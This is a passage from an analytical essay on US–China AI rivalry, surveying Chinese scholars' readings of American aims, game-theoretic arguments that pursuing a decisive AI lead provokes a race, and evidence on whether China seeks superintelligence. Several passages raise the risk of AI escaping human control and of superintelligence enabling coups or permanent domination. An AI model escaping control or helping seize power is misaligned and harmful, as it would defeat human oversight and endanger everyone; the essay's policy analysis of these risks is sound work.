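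Only two of these works come near the idea of lock-in. One is the article by Lu and Cai Yue, which describes a gap that China cannot cross. The other is Cai Cuihong's *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* (2025) ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?"), written for a Chinese journal of world politics. She says China worries that the United States will use export controls, alliances and a technological blockade to keep it "permanently locked" into a restricted niche, unable to break through in large models and semiconductors. She presents this as a Chinese perception and does not say that it is correct.

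Much like the American case, she also describes how a country that leads in computing power, data and models can use each to improve the others, so that its advantage compounds and power can shift between states within years instead of decades. But she does not think this would give one country lasting control, because no country or company holds every layer. Nvidia, TSMC and Samsung dominate the hardware, American and Chinese companies compete in models, and applications such as TikTok have an influence of their own. She discusses superintelligence as a danger that all of humanity would face together, not as something Washington might win.

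Lu and Cai Yue describe AI as a fairly immature technology with uncertain returns. They fear that China will be stuck permanently in the second rank because the United States controls the tools for catching up. China could escape, they argue, by making its own tools and relying on open-source models, and they recommend doing both. Their fear only partly resembles the American fear of lock-in, because many Americans have in mind a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove.

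The three Chinese articles on American strategy cite White House documents, Commerce Department rules, defence budgets and think-tank studies. None cites Aschenbrenner or Amodei. Cai Cuihong does cite two RAND publications on AGI and national security, and takes from one the idea that AI may reward whoever moves first. Three articles are a small sample, and all date from 2025, before Anthropic's *2028* paper. Still, their citations suggest that American laws and budgets shaped these scholars' view of the United States more than American essays did.

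Cai Cuihong describes a "mirrored fear" between the two countries, in which the leading power exaggerates the rising power's hostility and the rising power overestimates the leading power's intention to suppress it. Americans worry that they could lose their lead within a few years, and Chinese worry that Washington will shut them out before they catch up. Both think time is short, so they take offensive steps in the name of defence. One of her examples is export controls. When Washington tightens them, China speeds up its own research, which makes Washington more anxious.

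### A world that runs on American technology

In the interview with Guancha.cn, Cai Cuihong argues that in Trump's second term Washington now wants to dominate the AI ecosystem that the rest of the world uses, as well as deny chips to China. Her main evidence is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which promises to export the whole American "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to allies and partners. She also finds the second Trump administration more transactional than Biden's, with more room for the president to make deals.

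Lu and Cai Yue read American policy similarly. They list "global market dominance" among its priorities and describe tougher controls on China and the worldwide expansion of American industry as parts of one policy, in which the controls keep China out of the system while exports bring other countries in.

Power of this kind comes from dependence. A government that has built its services on American chips and cloud companies would find it expensive to change suppliers. The dependence can last for decades, but customers can still leave if someone offers them something better. This is why Cai Cuihong pays close attention to open models. She wants China to give countries such as France and Japan another option, and says it should not replace their dependence on the United States with dependence on itself.

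The interview took place after the release of Kimi K3, amid reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models. Cai Cuihong thinks Washington would not need a formal ban, because procurement rules, the Entity List and security warnings could make Chinese models too risky for American companies to use. In her view, Washington's greatest fear is that more pressure would lead Chinese developers to stop chasing closed American models and build a worldwide ecosystem around open models instead.

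Her interviewer asked whether American pressure might strengthen China's AI industry, and she declined to say yes. She said costs would rise first and Chinese substitutes would come later. If companies duplicated one another's work or made poor substitutes, the pressure could make the gap last longer. She also pointed out that Moonshot acknowledges in its technical report on Kimi K3 that the model trails the strongest American ones.

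The interviewer then raised the American AI researcher Gary Marcus's view that the United States cannot win the race. Cai Cuihong took from it that AI competition is not a single contest that one side settles "once and for all". Anthropic similarly rejects the idea of a finish line. But Cai still expects states to compete for chips, computing power, data and military uses, which remain scarce even though models spread easily.

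### The companies' interest

Chinese state media put more weight on American companies. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026), an English-language article from the Communist Party's main newspaper, appeared in June, about six weeks after Anthropic's *2028* paper. It discusses a story by the American journalist Taylor Lorenz, who found that an organisation called Build American AI had hired a marketing firm to run an influencer campaign that promoted American AI and presented Chinese AI as a threat.

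The article quotes Lu Chuanying, the Tongji professor, as saying that such campaigns have a political purpose, to push the US government towards harsher sanctions, and a commercial one, to keep Chinese companies out of world markets and protect the market share of American ones. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank under the Ministry of State Security, emphasizes the US government's own motives. She argues that it sees leadership in AI as central to its global leadership, and that it stretches the idea of national security to justify containing China and to bring its allies along.

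The article describes Anthropic as a company that has accused Chinese firms of "illegally" obtaining its data. Two months later, Cai Cuihong told Guancha.cn that Anthropic puts American strategic advantage before short-term revenue and supports strict chip controls and action against distillation. Both measures are among the main demands of the *2028* paper. Neither description mentions Anthropic's stated reason for them, its fear of AI-powered repression that nobody can overthrow, so Chinese readers of these two texts would see the restrictions without the American argument for them.

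Cai Cuihong doubts that companies simply direct American policy. The government needs their models, chips and engineers, and they need its energy permits, contracts and export licences. The companies also disagree with one another about chip controls and other policies. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has argued against banning Chinese models, and start-ups worry that only large companies could afford to comply with heavy regulation. Commercial interest can explain much of the lobbying that Transformer documented, but not, by itself, the controls that cost Nvidia so many sales.

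Lu and Cai Yue put more weight on ideology. They attribute the second Trump administration's policy partly to a "technology right" around Sacks and Michael Kratsios, whose members believe that ethical rules and regulators would give America's rivals the advantage.

The works in this table come from a handful of scholars, so they show the range of Chinese readings better than their popularity.

| Reading of the American aim | Who puts it forward | How far they take it |
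|---|---|---|
| Stopping China's development | Lu and Cai, Cai Cuihong, Li Yan in People's Daily Online | The most common reading, and usually the central one |
| Preserving hegemony in the familiar sense | Ding and Jiang, Lu and Cai, Li Yan | Almost as common, often as a set phrase |
| Making China's inferiority permanent | Lu and Cai, Cai Cuihong | Rare; an American aim for the first two, a Chinese worry for the third |
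| Making other countries depend on American AI | Cai Cuihong, Lu and Cai | More prominent since the Action Plan |
| Serving American companies | Lu Chuanying in People's Daily Online | A supporting motive, rarely the only one |

### Writers who reject the zero-sum reading

Some Chinese scholars think it is a mistake to talk about AI as a decisive race. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), an article in an academic journal of international politics, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue against treating AI as a new atomic bomb. Their targets are mostly Western. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison proposed controls modelled on nuclear arms control, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to restrict the spread of frontier AI in a similar way, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for an AI agency like the one for atomic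 energy.

Su and Jia first object to the theory that power goes to the country that first masters a leading technology. They prefer the view of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who stresses how widely a technology spreads through an economy. Electricity, for example, took about 50 years to raise productivity substantially. They argue that AI is more like solar power than nuclear technology, because it grows through open research and gains its value from uses that nobody can list in advance, whereas governments could keep nuclear technology in a few secret facilities.

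They also argue that a nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but may not know where it is, while with AI neither the regulator nor the developer can say beforehand what the danger will be. Inspections designed to locate a known danger may therefore not work for AI.

They think the analogy can itself do harm by encouraging governments to treat AI as a security matter, make research secret and spend so much on AI that they neglect whatever technology comes next. The related comparison with the Cold War makes relations between China and the United States look like the old contest between the Soviet and American blocs, which hardly traded with each other. China and the United States do trade with each other, and other countries now have much more influence on the outcome.

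If Su and Jia are right, a lead of several months would make very little difference. But the strongest American claim is that AI could speed up its own improvement, and the history of electricity does not refute it. A military or scientific breakthrough might then matter long before the technology had spread through the economy. Su and Jia's position also suits China, whose developers rely on open models and are hurt by controls on the spread of technology, though it may still be right. Their warning about secrecy and overspending applies to Beijing as much as to Washington.

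Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, rejects the choice between competition and cooperation. *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"; Qi, 2025), published in the same issue as Su and Jia's article, classifies relations between states by how much damage an AI application could do and how easily people can identify the danger.

| | Danger easy to identify | Danger hard to identify |
|---|---|---|
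| **High risk** | Joint prevention | Race and confrontation |
| **Lower risk** | Joint development | Cautious separation |

Faulty algorithms and data leaks are fairly easy to identify because engineers can test for them. The effects of AI in a military command system are much harder to foresee because they depend on interactions among many systems and people. Rivals who distrust each other may still work together against a serious danger that both can see. They are most likely to race when the stakes are high and neither can tell what the other's systems might do. Jervis made a similar point about weapons whose purpose a rival cannot judge. Better tests for dangerous AI might therefore ease the rivalry somewhat, since Qi allows that a relationship can move from one type to another.

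Qi is less hopeful about military AI. In June 2026 he wrote *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) for China-US Focus, an English-language site that the China–United States Exchange Foundation in Hong Kong runs for foreign readers. He warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". Each fears falling behind, so each invests more and treats the other's new weapons as pressure to do the same. Both may end up with better weapons and a greater risk of accidental war.

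Qi adds that this is worse than a security dilemma, because both countries hope to use the new technology to change the status quo in their own favour. This is notable from a Chinese scholar, since officials in Beijing usually describe China's military development as defensive, as do Ding and Jiang. Qi's description makes the contest less like the stag hunt in the background section and more like the prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance achieves much less. He urges both governments to abandon zero-sum thinking, but he describes their present struggle for military advantage as "a classic zero-sum dynamic".

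Cai Cuihong responds to zero-sum thinking with the idea of "symbiotic rivalry", a phrase she traces to a review in *The Economist* of a book by the historian Niall Ferguson. She is arguing against the "Thucydides Trap", Allison's idea that war tends to follow when a rising power causes fear in the leading one. She agrees that AI makes the trap more dangerous in some ways, because power shifts faster, each side finds it harder to judge the other's models, and civilian systems can quickly be put to military use.

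But she argues that three ties limit how far the rivalry can go. Chip supply chains run through so many countries that breaking them would hurt everyone. Cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and other such dangers cross borders, so neither state can deal with them alone. And researchers in both countries share open-source code, tests and conferences, which gives each side a more accurate picture of the other.

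The first of these ties is weakening. Lu and Cai Yue doubt that the two countries can soon reverse their separation in AI, and Washington has since acted against chip smuggling and against Chinese companies renting chips abroad. Cai Cuihong's advice would weaken the tie further, because she wants China to develop its own chips and depend less on foreign ones. That is sensible protection against American pressure, but if it succeeds, China and American suppliers will have less to lose from a complete break. Her case for restraint would then rest mainly on the shared dangers.

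### What public texts reveal about belief

None of these authors writes in a free press, so what they publish may differ from what they think. How much an article reveals about its author's views depends on where it appears and who is meant to read it.

Party journals such as *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal of theory, have the most authority. Leaders use them to tell officials what the party thinks, so they are good evidence of the official line but reveal little of the debate behind it. Foreign-language state media such as People's Daily Online are meant to persuade readers abroad, so their articles show which motives Beijing would like foreigners to attribute to the United States.

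Academic journals leave more room for disagreement. Reviewers expect evidence, and authors compete to make original arguments. But they work at state universities, and some hold state grants, as Cai Cuihong and Su and Jia did for their articles. They are free to criticise Washington but cannot criticise their own leaders as sharply. This bias makes hostile readings of the United States look somewhat more common than they may be in private.

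Chinese and American scholars and former officials also meet in unofficial "Track II" dialogues. Qi writes that such meetings on AI have already influenced policy. Participants can speak more frankly there because their remarks aren't published under their names. But accounts of these meetings are imperfect evidence, because outsiders usually rely on one participant's memory, the organisers choose who attends, and the Chinese participants know that their words may reach Washington. A private remark is most convincing when the same person has written something similar in Chinese for readers at home.

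Three of these scholars make similar arguments to different audiences. Lu Chuanying's journal article discusses energy, party politics, military risk and areas for cooperation, while his remarks in People's Daily Online reduce the American motive to sanctions and market share. The simpler version suits propaganda, but both describe an attempt to hold China back. Cai Cuihong tells both fellow scholars and the general readers of Guancha.cn that the US is making a long-term effort to restrict China. In both Chinese and English, Qi calls for moving beyond simple rivalry. This consistency makes it more likely that they mean what they write, although a scholar can also repeat a safe opinion everywhere.

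Statements that do not flatter the author's own side deserve more weight. Cai Cuihong told a patriotic readership that American pressure might leave China further behind, and told fellow scholars that rising powers overestimate the hostility they face. Qi wrote that China, too, wants to change the balance of power. Neither writer had an obvious propaganda motive for these statements.

Because of censorship, no Chinese journal would print a claim that China itself seeks lasting dominance through AI, so we can't infer anything about China's aims from the absence of such claims. But Chinese writers can safely accuse the United States of seeking it. If Lu, Ding, Jiang or Cai Cuihong had believed in 2025 that Washington was close to an irreversible victory through superintelligence, they could have said so, and their editors would probably have accepted it. They wrote instead about chips, markets,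 alliances and missiles, probably because they did not yet expect AI to become so powerful so soon. Their fear of the United States could grow if that expectation changes.

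## The argument that the case for a lead provokes the race it fears

If Chinese strategists came to expect superintelligence as soon as Aschenbrenner and Amodei do, they could adopt most of the American case for a lead by swapping the two countries' names. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), identifies four assumptions behind the advice to race, none of which mentions a particular country: that someone can build AGI soon, that sole control of it would give a decisive advantage, that a country's security depends on who gains that advantage, and that a rival is racing or probably will.

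*Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis, identifies two further claims that do. The United States must be able to get such AI soon enough to justify the effort, and it must be a good thing if the United States has it. The table also includes the claim about human enforcers that the American case starts from.

| Premise | Does it hold as well from Beijing? |
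|---|---|
| AGI or superintelligence is feasible soon | Equally well, since it is about the technology |
| AI can replace soldiers and police who might refuse orders | Equally well, for any government that has it |
| Sole control of such AI gives a decisive advantage | Equally well, since it is also about the technology |
| Our security depends on who gets it first | Equally well |
| Our rival is racing or soon will be | Better, on the public record |
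| We can win | Much less well |
| Our victory would be good for the world | Only for those who trust the Chinese Communist Party with such power |

Chinese leaders can find American statements that support the premise about security. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) cite Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" as a clear reason for the Chinese and Russian governments to worry.

Beijing also has better public evidence than Washington does that its rival wants to race. Chinese analysts can cite a congressional commission that asked for an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and a White House plan about winning the race. American analysts have to infer a Chinese AGI programme from scattered signs, and Mateusz found in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had not said clearly whether it wanted AGI.

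### Where the two fears differ

The United States is ahead in AI. Americans fear that China will overtake them, but if present trends continue, Beijing should expect the United States to win. Chinese leaders therefore have more reason to fear losing than Americans do, though they also have less to gain from racing.

An example from Katzke and Futerman helps show why. Suppose American leaders could build a superintelligence now, with a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. They believe that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which they consider just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will then build, because building carries the smaller risk.

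In general, such a government will accept added risk up to the amount by which racing reduces its rival's chance of winning. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that the United States will win. If racing could remove that chance entirely, they would accept almost a 50 percent risk of losing control. But China has far less compute, and racing might only lower that chance from 50 to 40 percent. Chinese leaders would then accept at most 10 percentage points of extra risk. A state in this position may prefer to steal the leader's work, bargain with the leader or invest in other uses of AI.

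Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia if the United States stays a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would. The company, project leader or security agency in control of a superintelligence would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. A race would increase this risk because developers would work quickly and in secret. The risk of a coup weakens the argument that an American victory would protect democracy. But the two systems still aren't equal, since Americans have elections, courts and a free press with which to resist.

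The two sides also fear unequal harms. Many Americans fear a loss of liberty everywhere, while Chinese writers mostly fear subordination to a foreign power. Losing liberty would be worse for most people, because they can keep many of their freedoms in a country that has to defer to a stronger one.

It is not necessarily worse for Chinese policymakers. Anthropic's distinction between the Chinese people and their rulers is morally important, but it can't reassure party leaders, because Anthropic wants to limit their power.

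The United States and China can face the same strategic situation even if they differ morally. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a country's interests from the claim that racing is morally right. Whether racing is right depends on what the winner would do with its power, while whether it serves a country's interests depends on what each government expects the other to do and how it values the results for itself. In a game like the stag hunt, China's payoffs are therefore based on how its leaders value the outcomes, even if a fair-minded observer would value them differently.

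Even if the United States would use a decisive advantage only to stop aggression, the commitment problem would remain. American democracy would ease Chinese leaders' fear only if it gave them a guarantee that they could check and that a future president could not withdraw. Without one, a well-meaning United States could frighten China as much as a predatory one. The moral difference between the two still matters to Americans deciding how much risk a lead is worth.

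### From an American declaration to a Chinese race

The charge of provocation describes a chain of events:

1. The United States publicly adopts the case for a decisive lead.
2. Chinese leaders raise their estimate of the danger of coming second.
3. They put more money into frontier AI, make the work more secret and accept more risk.
4. Washington takes these changes as proof that China was racing all along, and commits itself more firmly to a lead.

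Public adoption would have to show in budgets, laws and presidential orders, not just in essays, and so far the evidence is mixed. Katzke and Futerman judged in December 2024 that the idea of a race to superintelligence had not yet had much influence on American military and industrial policy, which aimed at a general technological advantage over China. The AI Action Plan made dominance an official goal in 2025, but David Sacks was thinking mainly of markets. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. They take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

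The best evidence of greater fear in Beijing would be Chinese documents, written for Chinese officials, that cite American statements and take AGI more seriously than earlier documents from the same offices did. Their timing would also matter, because American products can cause alarm without any declaration. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws on its own. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst, reacting to what the model could do, said China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. If American capabilities alone frighten Beijing, quieter language would remove only part of the fear.

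The third link requires China to change its behavior. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several patterns that would be unlikely in a real race but were still common in 2025. Governments invested relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers released many frontier models for anyone to download. A reversal of these patterns in China would support the charge if it followed American moves and had no better explanation. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. It also mentions investors' worries about making money from open models, so the reason may be commercial.

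Risk tolerance is harder to measure. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, but a low starting point is not evidence of a race. It would be stronger evidence if laboratories that used to test their models stopped, or if regulators began to waive their own rules to save time.

If the last link holds on Washington's side, US officials would cite new Chinese spending or secrecy as evidence of a long-standing plan, without asking whether China was responding to American actions. An intelligence assessment that seriously considered both explanations would be evidence against this link.

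Any of these links could fail. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding once the previous one had held, the whole chain would hold only about a quarter of the time. But the chain could do harm even if it stopped early, since American declarations could lead China to speed up even if Washington understood why.

### Three separate charges

Critics often combine three charges against the case for a lead. It is *self-fulfilling* if it creates the race it describes. It is *self-defeating* if pursuing a lead shortens it or invites an attack. It is *self-confirming* if its supporters treat any Chinese move as evidence for it.

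One of these charges can be true without the others. If China has been racing since 2017, American essays from 2024 did not start the race, but American policy might still be shortening the US lead. Advocates of a lead might also ignore contrary evidence and still be right.

#### Self-fulfilling

Max Tegmark makes the boldest version of this argument in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He writes that if the West pursues the entente strategy, it "virtually guarantees" that China will do the same and that both will cut corners on safety. He also distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose massively if either reaches the finish line. He considers AGI a suicide race because he expects developers to build it before they know how to control it.

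This fits poorly with Tegmark's prediction about China. If Chinese leaders agreed that AGI would escape anyone's control, an American race would give them no reason to start their own, because a Chinese AGI would be just as ruinous. They would follow only if they believed American claims about AI's power and discounted Tegmark's warnings about its danger. That is quite possible. As he points out, Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that AI could escape human control but expect to avoid it, and Chinese leaders could be just as confident. But "virtually guarantees" is much too strong for a claim he supports with no evidence from China.

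Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more cautious. They set out their reasoning in a series of payoff tables, starting with the prisoner's dilemma they think advocates of racing have in mind and then changing two of its values.

| Outcome for one state | As advocates of racing see it | With the full risks of a race | With doubts about a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
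| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this argument, a race by both sides is worth less because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war, misuse and loss of control. Solving the technical problem of control would leave the other risks. Racing is also worth less when only one side does it, because even the winner might not get a decisive advantage. A rival only slightly behind may still be able to defend itself, and it may catch up by stealing the leader's model.

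They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the narrow sense that racing is no longer better in every case. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back are both worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. Holding back is never better, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

The argument for restraint depends on the further benefits that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect from cooperation, such as shared safety research and rules that both sides can verify. If these benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, holding back would be better whenever the rival was more likely than not to do the same.

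American declarations could then decide whether China races, because they affect what Beijing expects. A state that races may convince its rival that it must race too to avoid domination. It may also lead the rival to conclude, wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more confident about these effects on perceptions than about the real incentives in their tables. They also argue that there was no race to AGI in 2025. The charge that American warnings of a race are self-fulfilling depends on this, or at least on real uncertainty about it, because warnings cannot start a race that is already under way.

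Rendall and colleagues, whose paper brings the argument up to October 2026, write that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public, but "may feel compelled to do so" if the idea of a race takes hold. They compare the technology companies' lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and an interest in a competitive policy exaggerated foreign threats. They also add the danger of losing control of the technology to two risks familiar from earlier arms races, being overtaken and starting a war. A country that provoked a race could therefore win it and still suffer a catastrophic loss of control.

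#### Self-defeating

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They conclude that Beijing would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would try to copy it or stop it. Their argument does not require China to be harmless or uninterested in AGI. The American lead would be short if Chinese spies could steal the results, but security good enough to stop them would give China more reason to attack. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes a shorter version of the argument, in which China must choose between permanent subordination and military action. A later section considers how likely such an attack would be.

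Katzke and Futerman reject three ways the United States might escape this dilemma. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to race either. Washington might hide its progress, but China could watch American energy use, supply chains and researchers. Or China might expect to win and so see no need to attack. But the race would then be too close to give the United States extra time for safety work, which is one of the main reasons Amodei and Aschenbrenner give for wanting a lead.

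They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than one in nine. They infer that an agreement could last even if inspections were far from perfect.

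This threshold is low because the payoff for holding back while a rival races is only slightly below the payoff for a race by both. If holding back alone has a payoff of −10 instead of 0, a state needs to be 58 percent sure that its rival will also hold back, and at −100 it needs to be 93 percent sure. Katzke and Futerman say that a government regards being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case. They can answer that a race by both would be nearly as bad, which would lower the threshold again. So their optimism depends on governments believing that a race would be about as dangerous as defeat. American writing about "complete dominance" makes defeat look worse to Beijing and American restraint look less likely, and both give Beijing more reason to race.

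A milder version of the charge concerns chips. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an Asia Society essay by Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in China, argues that withholding chips speeds up the development of Chinese alternatives and deprives Washington of leverage. Graylin thinks American policy assumes a prisoner's dilemma where a repeated stag hunt would often fit better. But he agrees that national security is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and he grants that controls on chipmaking equipment have limited China's abilities in the short term. A policy with long-run drawbacks can still be worth having if the critical years come soon, as Anthropic believes they will.

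#### Self-confirming

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who stresses how slowly technologies spread, makes this argument against the *2028* paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a 2026 issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He compares the paper to religious dogma and accuses Anthropic of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. The paper gives only two scenarios, a commanding democratic lead and a close contest that ends with authoritarian rule setting the norms. Ding also observes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, whereas the paper predicts it by 2028. Despite the later date, the paper still concludes that America must act within a short period.

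One passage in the paper gives some support to his complaint, because it treats Chinese complaints about export controls as confirmation that the controls work but discounts Chinese claims that they are futile. Anthropic quotes Chinese executives who say that the lack of American chips hurts them, and it says that the Chinese sources calling the controls futile seem to be mainly officials and state media, who are probably trying to influence Washington.

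Still, it is reasonable to trust executives more than officials when the executives are admitting a weakness. Anthropic also has evidence that does not depend on what anyone in China says. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. This part of the case can be tested, because much higher output from Huawei would count against it. The paper offers no similar test for its claims about Beijing's aims.

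The H200 chip shows why such a test is needed. After Washington allowed its sale, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying it. In 2026, Graylin cited remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that none had yet been sold. Americans can call this a drive for independence from American technology, but they could also have called large purchases racing. To learn anything from the episode, analysts would have had to say beforehand which choice would count against a Chinese race to AGI. Lu and Cai's reading of the H20 decisions has the same flaw.

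### Four objections

Many supporters of a lead say that China would race whatever the United States did. If that were true, the charge that seeking a lead provokes the race would fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race an opponent certain to race regardless, but they think no real government is so predictable. A more plausible claim is that China would compete hard anyway because AI is so valuable. Even then, American behaviour could affect how much Beijing spends on AGI in particular, how much it hides and how many risks it takes.

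The objection does not answer the charge that seeking a lead is self-defeating, because Katzke and Futerman assume from the start that China understands the stakes. But the objection does show that critics who ask supporters what evidence would change their minds should also say what Chinese behaviour would convince them that restraint had failed.

Silence about a real threat also does harm. Congress will not pay for defences against a danger that no one explains, companies will resist limits on their sales, and voters cannot judge a policy whose purpose their government hides. If Beijing does have expansionist aims, a long public silence could leave democracies as unprepared as Britain was in the 1930s. Critics of racing can hardly recommend secrecy, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Rendall and colleagues, count the loss of open debate among the dangers of a race.

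A government could reduce these harms by warning that AI might make tyranny permanent in any country, and by protecting its laboratories from theft, without promising "unchallenged" superiority. Beijing has less reason to fear a warning about the technology than a claim about who should control it. But a general warning may do less to persuade Congress, and it would not satisfy someone who thinks a Chinese victory is the most likely route to tyranny. A reader commenting on *The Hopium Wars* thinks the real disagreement is about which danger is greater. Critics such as Tegmark worry more about losing control of AI, while the commenter suspects that Amodei thinks lasting authoritarian rule is much more likely unless someone acts to prevent it.

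Private intentions tend to leak. Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project, although it was among the most secret programmes of its time. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be at least as visible because of the data centres and power it would need. If Beijing will find out anyway, there is little point in asking Americans to keep quiet. But Beijing cannot tell from a data centre whether its owner plans to use it for hospitals, banks or a military programme, and a public promise to use AI against "autocratic adversaries" encourages it to assume the worst. Hiding an aim that Beijing later discovers could be worse still, because the United States would then seem deceitful as well as threatening. If China fears the aim itself, the United States would have to change that aim to reassure it.

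The best-supported objection is that Chinese leaders pay little attention to what American companies and think tanks write. The Chinese articles on American strategy discussed above cite neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei. Rendall and colleagues, writing about preventive war, add that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This applies here too, since a leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will not start a race to build it in response to American essays about winning one.

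Essays alone are therefore unlikely to provoke China. They matter more if they influence American policy, which the same Chinese scholars follow closely. An American government that kept its controls and its goal of dominance would gain little by asking companies to write more gently about China.

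## Whether China is racing to superintelligence

American warnings can set off a Chinese race to superintelligence only if China is not already racing for its own reasons. Whether China is racing depends partly on what counts as a race. A government may want to lead in AI as it would in cars or solar panels, with more customers, better products and more say over technical standards. It may want AGI because machines that do most cognitive work would be useful to a country with a shrinking workforce. Or it may want superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage. A government seeking a decisive advantage would probably concentrate its chips and engineers, keep the work secret and try to avoid any delay, while one that only wanted to lead would spread its chips and engineers across the economy.

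China plainly wants to lead in AI. Several Chinese companies and state-backed institutes also want AGI, and the government has begun to encourage them. There is very little public evidence that Chinese leaders are seeking a decisive advantage through superintelligence, although some work in Chinese laboratories in 2026 would be useful to a government seeking one.

### Who tells the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the University of Cambridge, found that almost all the people and organisations claiming that China is racing to superintelligence are associated with the United States. He traced the claim to them in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) and again, with co-authors, in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026).

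This matters because a national race would be hard to organise without discussing it in Chinese. Beijing would have to tell provinces, banks and companies what to build, as it did in 2017 when it announced its AI goals for 2030. But the origin of a claim does not show whether it is true, and censorship makes the lack of discussion in Chinese weaker evidence.

American authors can also rely on Chinese evidence. CSET's *China’s Advanced AI Research*, for example, describes work at about 30 Chinese organisations on conventional AI, brain-inspired AI and links between brains and computers. It concludes that China sees this research as leading towards general AI. CSET is American and has close ties to the officials behind the 2022 export controls, but anyone who reads Chinese can check what the institutes publish. Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding is a good reason to ask American authors for such evidence,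 but it doesn't justify dismissing the evidence they have.

China's past policy is also hard to reconcile with a long-standing race. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment divide China's AI policy since 2017 into four periods. After an early boom, the Communist Party spent 2020 to late 2022 reasserting control over technology companies, then loosened restrictions to revive economic growth. Leaders who expected the first country with superintelligence to rule the world would hardly have spent two years disciplining the companies that could build it. But the fourth period began with DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, and leaders may have changed their minds since.

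*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces China's approach to AI to its long practice of treating science as a main driver of development and state-building. That practice could explain heavy spending on AI even if China's leaders don't believe in superintelligence.

### A plan to use AI everywhere

The State Council's AI Plus guidelines of August 2025 are mainly about adoption. They aim for more than 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) finds the same emphasis in the party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), which treat AI as a general-purpose technology for every sector of the economy.

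The final plan of March 2026 goes a little further, promising to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which was a reasonable reading in 2017. Zilan Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that this reading is no longer reasonable, because the new plan has a separate term for general-purpose models and treats the two as different projects. She also notes that AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary.

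China's top leaders have heard of AGI. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi Jinping. According to Qian, Zheng thinks AGI would have to sense its physical and human surroundings and adjust its behaviour to them, as well as process data. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is American slang for being convinced that AGI is near and will change everything.

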